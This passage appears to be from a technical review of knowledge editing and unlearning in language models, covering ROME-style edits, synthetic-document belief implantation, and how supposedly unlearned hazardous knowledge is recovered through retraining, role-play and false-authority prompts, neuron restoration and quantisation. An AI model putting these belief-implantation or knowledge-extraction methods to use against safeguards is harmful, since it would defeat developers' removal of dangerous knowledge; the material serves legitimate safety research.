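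A more worrying possibility is that the mask may have learned a general preference for likely answers. Training rewarded old objects, which in CounterFact are the true ones, and the 1,700 test edits had only 204 different old objects. If the mask made common languages or large cities more likely, it could restore some right answers even if no memory of the particular subject survived. Holmov and colleagues partly address this with 1,000 edits from ten relations that were not used to train the mask. In GPT-2 XL, the mask restored the preference for the old object in 77% of these edits, so a learned preference is unlikely to explain most of the effect. The evidence for Llama-3.2 is much weaker, because the figure was 59% and choosing between the two objects at random would give 50%.

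### When the prompt mentions the old answer

Sometimes an edited model goes back to its old answer even though its weights haven't changed since the edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary question but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the question. They used three kinds of text, which for the Eiffel Tower example would be a Wikipedia summary of Paris, the word "Paris" repeated, and a question such as "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?"

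After an edit with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer in 72.5% of test cases when a Wikipedia summary was placed before the prompt. The rate was 55.0% with ROME and 52.8% with MEMIT. When a question was placed before the prompt instead, the rate was lower, at 34.5% with AlphaEdit and 38.4% with ROME.

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or an older method, MEND, had already gone back to the old answer. These numbers are therefore not estimates of how often edits fail in general. They did not use AlphaEdit to select the cases, but with Wikipedia summaries it still did worse than the methods they did use.

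The inserted text seems to affect the edit in two ways. It weakened the build-up of the new answer at the last token of the subject's name, in roughly layers 5 to 15. This may be because ROME and similar methods compute their keys with only short text before the name, so a long passage about Paris could produce a pattern at "Tower" that matches the key less well. In later layers, certain attention heads added the old answer at the end of the prompt. When Xie and colleagues switched off the most prominent of these heads in a ROME-edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%.

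But all three kinds of text are about the old object and usually name it. Attention heads are good at copying words from earlier in a prompt, so some of the reversions may come from copying "Paris" out of the summary rather than from anything the weights store about the tower. The mask experiment is better evidence that the old fact survives, because its prompts didn't supply the answer.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared models before and after successful edits, without trying to reverse them. They split each answer's log-probability into contributions from every attention and MLP layer, and measured how editing changed each contribution. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, most of the increase for the new answer came from attention in the middle and later layers. Attention and MLP layers together made the old answer less likely.

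Four kinds of editing produced a similar pattern of contributions, including one that only states the new fact in the prompt. That kind changes no weights, so the old fact must still be stored. If a ROME edit redistributes the contributions in much the same way, it may also override the old fact without erasing it. The comparison is only suggestive, since the contributions show what a model computed and don't establish what its weights could still produce.

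Cao and colleagues used this analysis to build MEGA, an editing method that leaves the weights alone and shifts the activations of middle and later layers whenever a separate detector classifies a prompt as concerning the edited fact. On 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, MEGA scored 99% on edited prompts, 93% on paraphrases and 87% on unrelated facts, compared with 100%, 80% and 86% for ROME. MEGA certainly leaves the old fact in place, yet it does as well as ROME on these standard measures, so they can't show that a fact has been replaced.

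The two methods differ more when a prompt casts doubt on the new answer. On two such tests, ROME kept the new answer in only 36% and 7% of cases, while MEGA kept it every time.

### Consequences of a changed fact

Moving the tower to Rome should change many other answers as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes the ripple effect of an edit. They built a collection of 5,000 edits, RippleEdits, with questions about facts up to two steps away from the one edited. Applied to the tower, five of their six criteria look like this:

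| Criterion | Question after the move to Rome | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Compositionality I | Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber |
| Compositionality II | Where is the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair? | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Where is the Iron Lady? | Rome |
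| Relation specificity | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | 330 metres, as before |

The sixth criterion, preservation, applies to relations that can have several objects. For example, adding a new sibling for a person shouldn't erase the siblings already stored in the model.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five language models. The methods changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the criteria. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

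Later methods still struggle when a question has two steps. Cao and colleagues made 120 edits to well-known subjects from RippleEdits:

| Method | Model | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step | Other names for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 22% | 0% | 53% |
| ROME | Llama-2-7B | 20% | 4% | 73% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 24% | 0% | 22% |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | 18% | 3% | 79% |
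| New fact in the prompt | GPT-2 XL | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| MEGA | GPT-2 XL | 28% | 45% | 64% |
| MEGA | Llama-2-7B | 7% | 25% | 64% |

The river question belongs in the first column of results because the model has to find the tower's city before the river. The question about Gustave Eiffel's company belongs in the second because the model has to identify the tower before it can find the city. *SUIT* (2025) reports the same failure on 100 edits. Models edited with AlphaEdit or the new method, also called SUIT, answered nearly half of the river-type questions correctly, but both methods and MEMIT scored zero on the other type.

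A plausible explanation is the order in which a transformer computes things. A question that names the Eiffel Tower produces the edit's key at the edited layer. If the question only describes the tower, the model may not identify it until a later layer. By then the computation has passed the edited layer, and the city has to come from the layers above, which still hold Paris. MEGA's results fit this explanation, since MEGA acted on layers 31 to 47 of GPT-2 XL while ROME changed layer 17. But MEGA's detector may also have helped by recognising which questions related to the edit.

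*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tests GPT-J separately on 240 questions that need the edited fact in the first step and 359 that need it in the second. It varies which layers receive the edit and how many. It also tests each step on its own. If a model can answer both steps but not the combined question, it is failing to connect them.

### Longer chains and separate links

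The combined questions come from *MQuAKE* (2023), where each answer depends on a chain of two to four facts. With GPT-J, every editing method did much better on two-step questions than on longer ones, and scores fell as the number of edited facts in a chain rose. *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) reports that ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 38.5% on two-step questions, 30.3% on three-step questions and 16.7% on four-step questions.

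Part of this decline would occur without any edit. If a model got each step right 62% of the time, independently of the others, it would answer about 38% of two-step questions and 15% of four-step ones correctly. A fair test must therefore also measure how often the unedited model gives the old answers to the same questions.

A failed ripple test also doesn't prove that the edit left the old fact in place. GPT-2 XL may well store "the tallest structure in Paris is the Eiffel Tower" as a separate association, learned from sentences that said so. An edit could perfectly replace the link from the tower to Paris and still leave that association intact, so the model could give the old answer. A database can avoid this by storing the location once and deriving the rest from it, but a language model has learned many overlapping statements, and an editor who changes one has no list of the others.

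Researchers have tried to predict which related facts will change when one fact is edited. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares the directions in which training would adjust the weights to make each of two facts more likely. If the directions are similar, changing one fact should help to change the other. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. It calls logical generalisation the hardest of Cohen and colleagues' criteria, but in the results from *SUIT*, all three methods got about a fifth to a quarter of the logical generalisation questions right and none of the questions where the edited fact comes second.

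*MQuAKE* also proposes a method, MeLLo, that leaves the weights unchanged and keeps edited facts in a separate store. The model breaks a question into smaller ones, answers each, looks up the most relevant edited fact and checks whether that fact contradicts its answer. The model can then use a new location across several steps of reasoning, but that location is in a record anyone can read, and the network still holds the old one.

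### Teaching a false fact with documents

A developer who wants a model to place the tower in Rome could also train it on thousands of texts in which the tower stands there. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach, called synthetic document finetuning, with weight edits and prompting. Another language model writes a description of a world in which the false fact is true, then uses it to generate varied documents such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

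They inserted 24 false facts of varying plausibility. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the weight edits they used AlphaEdit, and for prompting they chose the most effective of 20 system prompts for each fact. They then measured what they call belief depth, meaning how closely an inserted fact behaves like one that the model learned in its original training. It has three parts:

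- Generality is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. For the cake example, they asked for the code of a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the fact survives a challenge. They told the model that someone had trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
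- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the false statement resemble those for true statements, according to probes.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. It often inserted one aspect of a fact without making the model's answers consistent. Prompting worked well at getting the model to apply a fact, but less well at getting it to keep the fact under pressure, when it often abandoned it. Training on documents did well at both, except with the least plausible facts. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

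Ordinary truth probes, trained on general statements, classified most of the false facts implanted by prompting or document training as true, and the original facts as false. Passing this test is weak evidence of replacement, since the model abandoned prompted facts when challenged. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate implanted false facts from true ones. These probes identified most of the false facts. The ones they missed were plausible events inserted by document training, including all those dated after the model's original training data ended.

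The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight edits. Each false fact came with a description several paragraphs long, which Slocum and colleagues had to break into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit. Many of these edits had long subjects, such as a particular amendment in a particular state and year, so the key included information about much more than the subject. Making more edits for each claim didn't reliably help. Weight edits are designed for short, simple changes such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and AlphaEdit would probably do better on that one.

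Document training also has the advantage that the documents can state many of the consequences outright, so the model has less to infer. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but worse on indirect ones. A varied set of documents placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome would probably include walking routes past the Colosseum and lists of the tallest structures in Paris that omit the tower. A model trained on them would learn many of the separate links that a ROME edit leaves unchanged.

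This result is awkward for efforts to control stored knowledge, because the more effective method doesn't require finding where a fact is stored or understanding the network. It needs far more text than a ROME edit, about 20 million tokens of documents for each fact. It also doesn't appear to remove the old fact. When Slocum and colleagues gave the cake documents to Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F, so the old temperature was still available but no longer treated as the right one.

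*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) even more clearly separates using a new fact from losing an old one. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact stated in a special tag before each document. They then put a fact the model had not seen before in the tag, and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

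Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations while it answered. In the original model, many more of these words appeared with a false fact in the tag than with an empty prompt. The trained model treated the same fact much like a true one. It was easier to persuade that the fact was false than a model trained on documents about that fact alone, but by several measures it had adopted a claim that its weights didn't contain. The training also included ordinary questions without a tag, which the model learned to answer as it had before, so if someone used a tag to place the tower in Rome and then deleted the tag, the model should answer "Paris" again.

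## Whether unlearning erases knowledge or hides it

If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a trace of Paris in the weights hardly matters as long as it never affects the model's output. But a trace matters a great deal when the goal is to remove the recipe for a nerve agent, because anyone who recovers it has the recipe. For unlearning, the user supplies a forget set of material to remove and usually a retain set of material to keep.

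### Three standards of erasure

A developer who says that a model has forgotten something may be claiming any of three things:

- The output standard: the model no longer gives the answer when people ask for it.
- The recovery standard: nobody can get the answer back from the weights, even by changing them.
- The retraining standard: the model matches one that never trained on the forget set.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the recovery standard precisely. In its example, the same model is trained twice, once in our world, where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and once in a world that differs only in that the founding year is 1949. If an unlearning method removes the year completely, nobody can tell from the weights after unlearning which world a model came from. The two sets of weights may still differ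 by chance, as they do between any two training runs.

In symbols, let $\theta$ be the weights after training, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning and $Y$ the right answer. Complete removal means

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount someone learns about $Y$ by seeing the weights. With two equally likely answers, it lies between zero and one bit. Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to facts that nobody could realistically guess from general knowledge.

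The retraining standard uses a different comparison. If $D$ is all the training data, $F$ the forget set and $\theta_D$ the weights that result from training on $D$, it requires

$$U(\theta_D) \sim \theta_{D \setminus F}$$

where $\sim$ means that the two sides have the same distribution over repeated training runs. This can hold even when the recovery standard fails. Suppose the forget set is a single guidebook. A model trained on everything else still learns from thousands of other texts that the tower is in Paris. The guidebook's publisher might be content with that, but it wouldn't help a person whose private address also appears on pages outside the forget set.

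### Two models with the same answers

Suppose a developer deletes every hint of the tower's location from the training data and trains a model on the rest. When this filtered model is asked where the tower is, its answer is a guess, perhaps Lyon or Brussels. The developer then builds a second network that contains a copy of the filtered model and a copy of an ordinary one, with a switch that lets only the filtered copy's predictions reach the output. The second network still stores the tower's location, but it gives the same answer as the filtered model to every possible prompt.

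No test based on answers can distinguish the two networks, however long it runs. Real tests are weaker still, since they cover only a small sample of possible prompts. But anyone who has the second network's weights can flip the switch and read "Paris".

Deeb and Roger made a less artificial example of a network that still stores information it no longer outputs. They taught a model the birth years of invented people by training some of its layers. They then froze those layers and trained others until the model stopped giving the years. Because the frozen layers hadn't changed, the information was still in the weights.

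The definition of complete removal also settles what counts as proof that a fact has survived. If the weights contain no information about the answer, then no operation $A$ that is itself ignorant of the answer can put any there:

$$I(A(U(\theta));\, Y) \le I(U(\theta);\, Y)$$

If a model reliably answers "1948" after someone rounds its weights, deletes a few of them or retrains it on unrelated facts, the year was still stored after unlearning. Retraining on a sentence that contains the year doesn't show this, because the model may have learned the answer from that sentence. A failed attempt to recover the year doesn't prove that it was erased, since a better attempt might succeed.

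### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the text that should follow it. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses the sign for the forget set and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This pushes down the probability of "Paris" after a prompt about the tower. The push has no natural end, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Going from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by as much as going from one in a thousand to one in a million. Training therefore goes on changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and its other abilities suffer. A common remedy, which Deeb and Roger call gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

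$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Suppressing the correct answer too strongly can also reveal it. Given a choice of four cities, a model with no information about the Eiffel Tower's location picks Paris about a quarter of the time. If a model never picks Paris, anyone who notices the pattern can infer that the tower is there. A score well below chance is therefore a sign that the knowledge remains.

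Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from 2024, makes the push fade. It compares the current probability with $P_0$, the probability in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. On each example, NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with a strength of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. Both $r$ and the strength start at 1. With $\beta = 1$, the strength falls to about 0.2% of its starting value when the answer's probability is a thousandth of its original value. A smaller $\beta$ makes the strength fall more slowly. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model.

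Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations. The developer picks a layer, a random direction $u$ of length one and a size $c$, and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the layer's activation on a text $x$, $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activation on it, and $R$ is the retain set. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards one meaningless vector, and the second keeps the activations on other text as they were. *Unlearning Inspired By Representation Engineering*, which describes RMU, gives the practical goal as lowering accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge without changing performance on general tests.

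A network can satisfy any of these objectives either by losing the knowledge or by blocking it on its way to the output. Gradient ascent and NPO depend only on the probability of certain texts, and RMU depends only on the activations at one layer. RMU even requires something like a switch, because the same weights have to produce the meaningless vector on hazardous text and normal activations on all other text.

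### What TOFU and WMDP measure

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. Researchers can train a reference model on only the authors to be kept with little compute, so TOFU is one of the few tests where they can check whether unlearning meets the retraining standard.

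Its main score is Forget Quality. For each question, the test divides the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded right one. If the wrong answers average 1% and the right one has 10%, the ratio is 0.1. A model that knew nothing should have a ratio near 1. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model, and Forget Quality is the p-value of that test. A high value means the statistical test found no clear difference between the models, which is more likely when there are few questions. Forget Quality also compares only the models' answers, so a model that withheld its knowledge well enough would pass.

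The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge. A developer trains the model to forget texts on these subjects and then gives it the questions. Each question has four options, so accuracy near 25%, the score expected from guessing, counts as success. In this form, WMDP tests only whether the model meets the output standard. Unlike TOFU, it concerns knowledge that a model picked up from a huge amount of ordinary training text, and usually nobody has trained a comparable model without that knowledge.

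### Relearning tests

If knowledge is hidden, a little training may uncover it. Early relearning tests measured how many training steps a model needed to answer questions about the forget set again. Deeb and Roger point out two problems with this measure. The step count means little unless it is compared with the count for a model that never saw the material, and some unlearning methods specifically make further training slower.

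Their own test checks for hidden facts without reteaching them. They apply an unlearning method to a set of independent facts, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and question it about the remaining fifth. If the model now answers correctly, the answers must have come from its weights, because the retraining didn't include them. The retraining seems to undo whatever was blocking the answers, even for facts it left out.

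Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, and the facts to be unlearned came from four datasets. The first contained the years of major twentieth-century events, and the second contained the birth years of invented people, which are certain to be independent of one another. The third came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and was split into two parts with different subjects. The fourth was a version of WMDP without questions that tested skills or repeated the same information. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

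Gradient difference and RMU both lowered accuracy on the forget set, while training on wrong answers had a smaller effect. After retraining, accuracy on the held-out facts returned close to its original level in every case. Deeb and Roger express this as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

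All the recovery rates were above 88%. These rates somewhat overstate how much was recovered, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original's lead over guessing. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of about 36%. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the information had survived.

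Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. On the twentieth-century dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until it ruined the model's performance on material meant to be kept, with accuracy on this retain set falling to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of the accuracy on the unlearned dates, so the method had not fully removed them.

Probes are a poor test of whether unlearning has erased knowledge. They fail to find the hazardous knowledge in RMU models, yet cleverly worded prompts can still draw it out. A probe reads only the activations that a given prompt produces, and RMU scrambles those activations.

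### Drawing out forgotten authors with prompts

Retraining requires access to the weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested how much an outsider could recover from an unlearned model by prompting alone. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. Four change the weights: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. The other two work through the prompt, for instance by showing the model examples that include a wrong answer to the question. The Forget Quality of these two fell almost to zero as the number of authors to forget grew, so the study attacked only the four that change the weights.

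Several of these had a Forget Quality above 0.91. But when another language model wrote prompts designed to draw out the answers, for example through role-play or false claims of authority, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked information about the forgotten authors, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, so a tester who used only those questions would have concluded that the information was gone.

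The leak rates are less reliable than they look. They come from 40 questions about two invented authors, which the attackers asked in eight styles of prompt. A judge model scored how much of the right answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Gupta and colleagues checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven.

One style also has the model continue a passage that already contains some of the target information, so part of the answer may come from the prompt. A reference model never trained on the two authors would also produce some apparent leaks by guessing a likely genre or birthplace. Its leak rate under the same attacks would be a better baseline than zero.

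Still, the rates after unlearning were so close to the rate before it that lucky guesses are unlikely to explain them fully. The authors could still be recovered despite high Forget Quality.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

Relearning and prompting can bring back hidden knowledge, but they don't show what had suppressed it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for the cause in individual neurons. They examined public models that had undergone cybersecurity unlearning and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The work was published in November and came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

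Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the study covered 23 models and the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. On the usual test, in which a model picks a letter from A to D, accuracy fell towards chance while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

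This comparison is a simple way to test for knowledge when a model's ability to pick letters is damaged, but it isn't conclusive alone. Some right answers can be easier to spot even without knowing cybersecurity, for example because they are worded more carefully. The original model had already passed every question in the comparison, so some of the questions probably had answers like this. A model that knew nothing about the subject might therefore rank the right answer first in well over a quarter of cases.

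The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Shone and Dunlap found two main ways the methods lower scores. Some of the details come from *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| | Added noise | Late suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Those that do best on the usual test | Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR |
| Change in neurons | Certain neurons become 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text and stay weak on other text | Neurons that were active on all text become 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times with TAR |
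| Apparent effect on the answer | Noise disrupts the computation | The middle layers compute the answer and the last layers suppress it |
| Damage to other text | Little | Considerable |

Shone and Dunlap compare the added noise to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular kind of input triggers. A short 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already described RMU in similar terms. It found that RMU mostly works by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the text is hazardous, and that a simple intervention to clear the junk restored most of the model's coherence. RMU trains the model to do nearly this, since the first term of its objective rewards a meaningless vector on hazardous text.

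In some of the 23 models, restoring a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the lost answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

Restoring the neurons is unlikely to have reinserted knowledge that the unlearning had removed, though this is possible in principle because restoring a neuron puts its old weights back. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap had to alter between 44 and 273 neurons to delete a single fact, for 15 of the 18 facts they tried. A few dozen neurons could therefore hardly store the answers to many separate cybersecurity questions, but they could easily hold one mechanism that interferes with all of them.

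Another experiment avoids the problem of reinserted weights. Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing only this direction raised the share of questions on which the models ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction shared by all the questions can't contain hundreds of different answers, so the answers must have been elsewhere in the network.

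The shares before the repair are below half. If they refer to the same questions as the count of 14 models, K-FADE and CUT are among the other nine, which seemed to have forgotten most, so those nine can't all be taken as successes.

The way researchers use WMDP may favour methods that hide knowledge. The questions cover facts that the forget set need not contain, so a method that removed only the facts in the forget set would score badly, because the model could still answer many of the questions. To score well, a method has to affect the whole subject, and a mechanism that reacts to cybersecurity text in general is an easy way to do this. Similarly, Deeb and Roger found that RMU did better than gradient difference when the forget set was related to the test questions but didn't necessarily contain the same facts.

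Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap draw much the same conclusion about today's tests. They suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge completely if that knowledge wasn't in the forget set, and they suggest keeping hazardous knowledge separate as soon as training begins. They did not test whether any of the 23 models could help someone carry out an attack.

### When compression brings knowledge back

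Hidden knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Before distributing a model, developers often compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. A common form, 4-bit quantisation, allows only 16 values within each group of weights. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes experiments from 2024 on Llama-2-7B in which this kind of rounding restored a substantial fraction of what unlearning had supposedly removed. A developer who tests only the full model might therefore conclude that unlearning worked, then release a compressed copy in which the knowledge has returned.

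A plausible explanation is that unlearning changes most weights very little, partly because larger changes would harm performance on the retain set. Suppose a weight is 0.52 before unlearning and 0.54 after, and compression rounds it to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.5, so rounding removes the change. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed model behaves much like a compressed copy of the original.

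Rounding also gives unusually clean evidence, because the rounding rule contains no information about what the model was supposed to forget. Anything that comes back after rounding was still in the weights after unlearning. By comparison, a relearning test needs carefully chosen facts to rule out reteaching, and a prompt may contain hints.

### Erasure in a network small enough to read

Complete erasure is possible in a network simple enough for someone to know what every number does. Take a tiny network that turns colours into vectors and then rebuilds the colours from them, and let $r$ be the direction, of length one, that represents red. Someone can suppress red by subtracting its component from each activation $v$ as the network runs:

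$$v' = v - (r \cdot v)\, r$$

If $v$ also has length one, the subtraction causes a squared error of $(r \cdot v)^2$, the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. Red loses everything, an orange at 45 degrees to red loses half its squared length, and a colour at right angles to red loses nothing. But the weights that encode red don't change, so red returns as soon as the subtraction stops.

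The person can erase red only if the network represents it in a dimension used for nothing else. They can then set to zero every weight that writes to that dimension or reads from it. No operation on the remaining weights will reveal how the network represented red, because nothing else in the network depended on it.

Language models rarely contain a target this easy to isolate. If concepts share dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, zeroing the dimensions for one concept damages others. If many components each contribute part of a fact, the fact would also survive the loss of a few. These obstacles concern what people can find and separate in a trained network, so they don't rule out a method that erases much more than gradient ascent or RMU.

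### Methods built to resist recovery

Some researchers say that they already have better methods. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)*, trace the failures to updates that are aimed too broadly. When gradient descent changes a weight matrix in response to one token, the change has the form

$$\Delta W \propto g\, a^{T}$$

where $a$ is the activation coming into the layer and $g$ shows how the loss depends on the layer's output. Much of $a$ is common to nearly all text. Suppose its first number is high for any piece of English prose and its second only for one dangerous fact, and that on this fact $a = (3, 1)$. Three quarters of the change then falls on weights that respond to ordinary prose. This harms the model in general, and further training on almost any text could reverse it.

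Sondej and Yang therefore identify the common parts of $a$ and $g$ with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They remove these parts before computing the update. In the example, $a$ becomes $(0, 1)$, and the update changes only weights that respond to the dangerous fact. The matrix $C$ in ROME similarly steers an edit away from common keys.

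When they applied this to WMDP facts in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy after an attempt to recover the facts dropped 80 times as much as with the best competing method on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios depend on how small the competing method's drop was. If it was a quarter of a percentage point, 80 times as much is 20 points, which could still leave a model well above chance.

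Unlearning methods may also have been changing the wrong weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) suggests that knowledge comes back partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, the table that supplies each token's starting vector. If the vector for a chemical's name already carries information about the chemical, changes to later layers leave that information in place, and retraining can make the model use it again. The paper proposes editing the embeddings as well. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that locates the features representing a concept before erasing it. It reports up to 38% more robustness than leading methods, but only modest gains in how much the model forgets.

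Resistance to relearning doesn't prove that knowledge has been erased. A network with scrambled weights would pass any relearning test, because it could no longer learn or answer much of anything. Researchers should therefore also check that the unlearned model keeps its other abilities and can learn unrelated new facts at a normal speed.

A method may also leave the hidden knowledge in place but make it harder to recover by retraining. TAR was designed to withstand such retraining, but according to Shone and Dunlap, it is one of the methods in which the middle layers still seem to compute the answer.

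The opposite mistake is to take any trace of the unlearning itself as proof that the knowledge survives. Membership inference uses a model's scores to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data, and TOFU studies often use it to measure privacy leaks. Deeb and Roger object that it doesn't show whether a model knows a given fact. An unlearned model might give unusually low probabilities to every sentence about one invented author, true or false. An observer could then tell that someone had tried to remove the author and that the model had failed to meet the retraining standard, but couldn't tell from those probabilities when the author was born.

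## Whether locating knowledge improves the change

Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME assume that knowing where a network stores a fact helps someone change it. ROME's good scores don't show that this assumption is right, because the method might work just as well at other layers. To test it, researchers have to make the same kind of change both where the fact seems to be stored and at other layers, then compare the results.

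### Causal tracing and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using the 28-layer GPT-J. They chose 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly, so that there was stored knowledge to locate. Causal tracing, which restores single activations in a damaged run to see which bring the answer back, pointed to different layers for different facts. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9 (counting from one), but many facts seemed to be at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds the right place to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact traced to layer 6 than for one traced to layer 18.

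For each fact and layer, they compared two numbers. The first is the tracing effect as a share of the total damage. Restoring activations that recover 25 of the 55 percentage points lost to noise gives a share of 0.45. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and used the token position with the largest effect. The second number is the rewrite score, which measures how far an edit raises the probability of the new object $o_*$ compared with how far it could have risen:

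$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P'[o_*] - P[o_*]}{1 - P[o_*]}$$

Here $P$ is the probability before the edit and $P'$ the probability after it.

At layer 6, the correlation between the two numbers was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful where tracing had found more of the fact. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict:

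| Information used to predict ROME's rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

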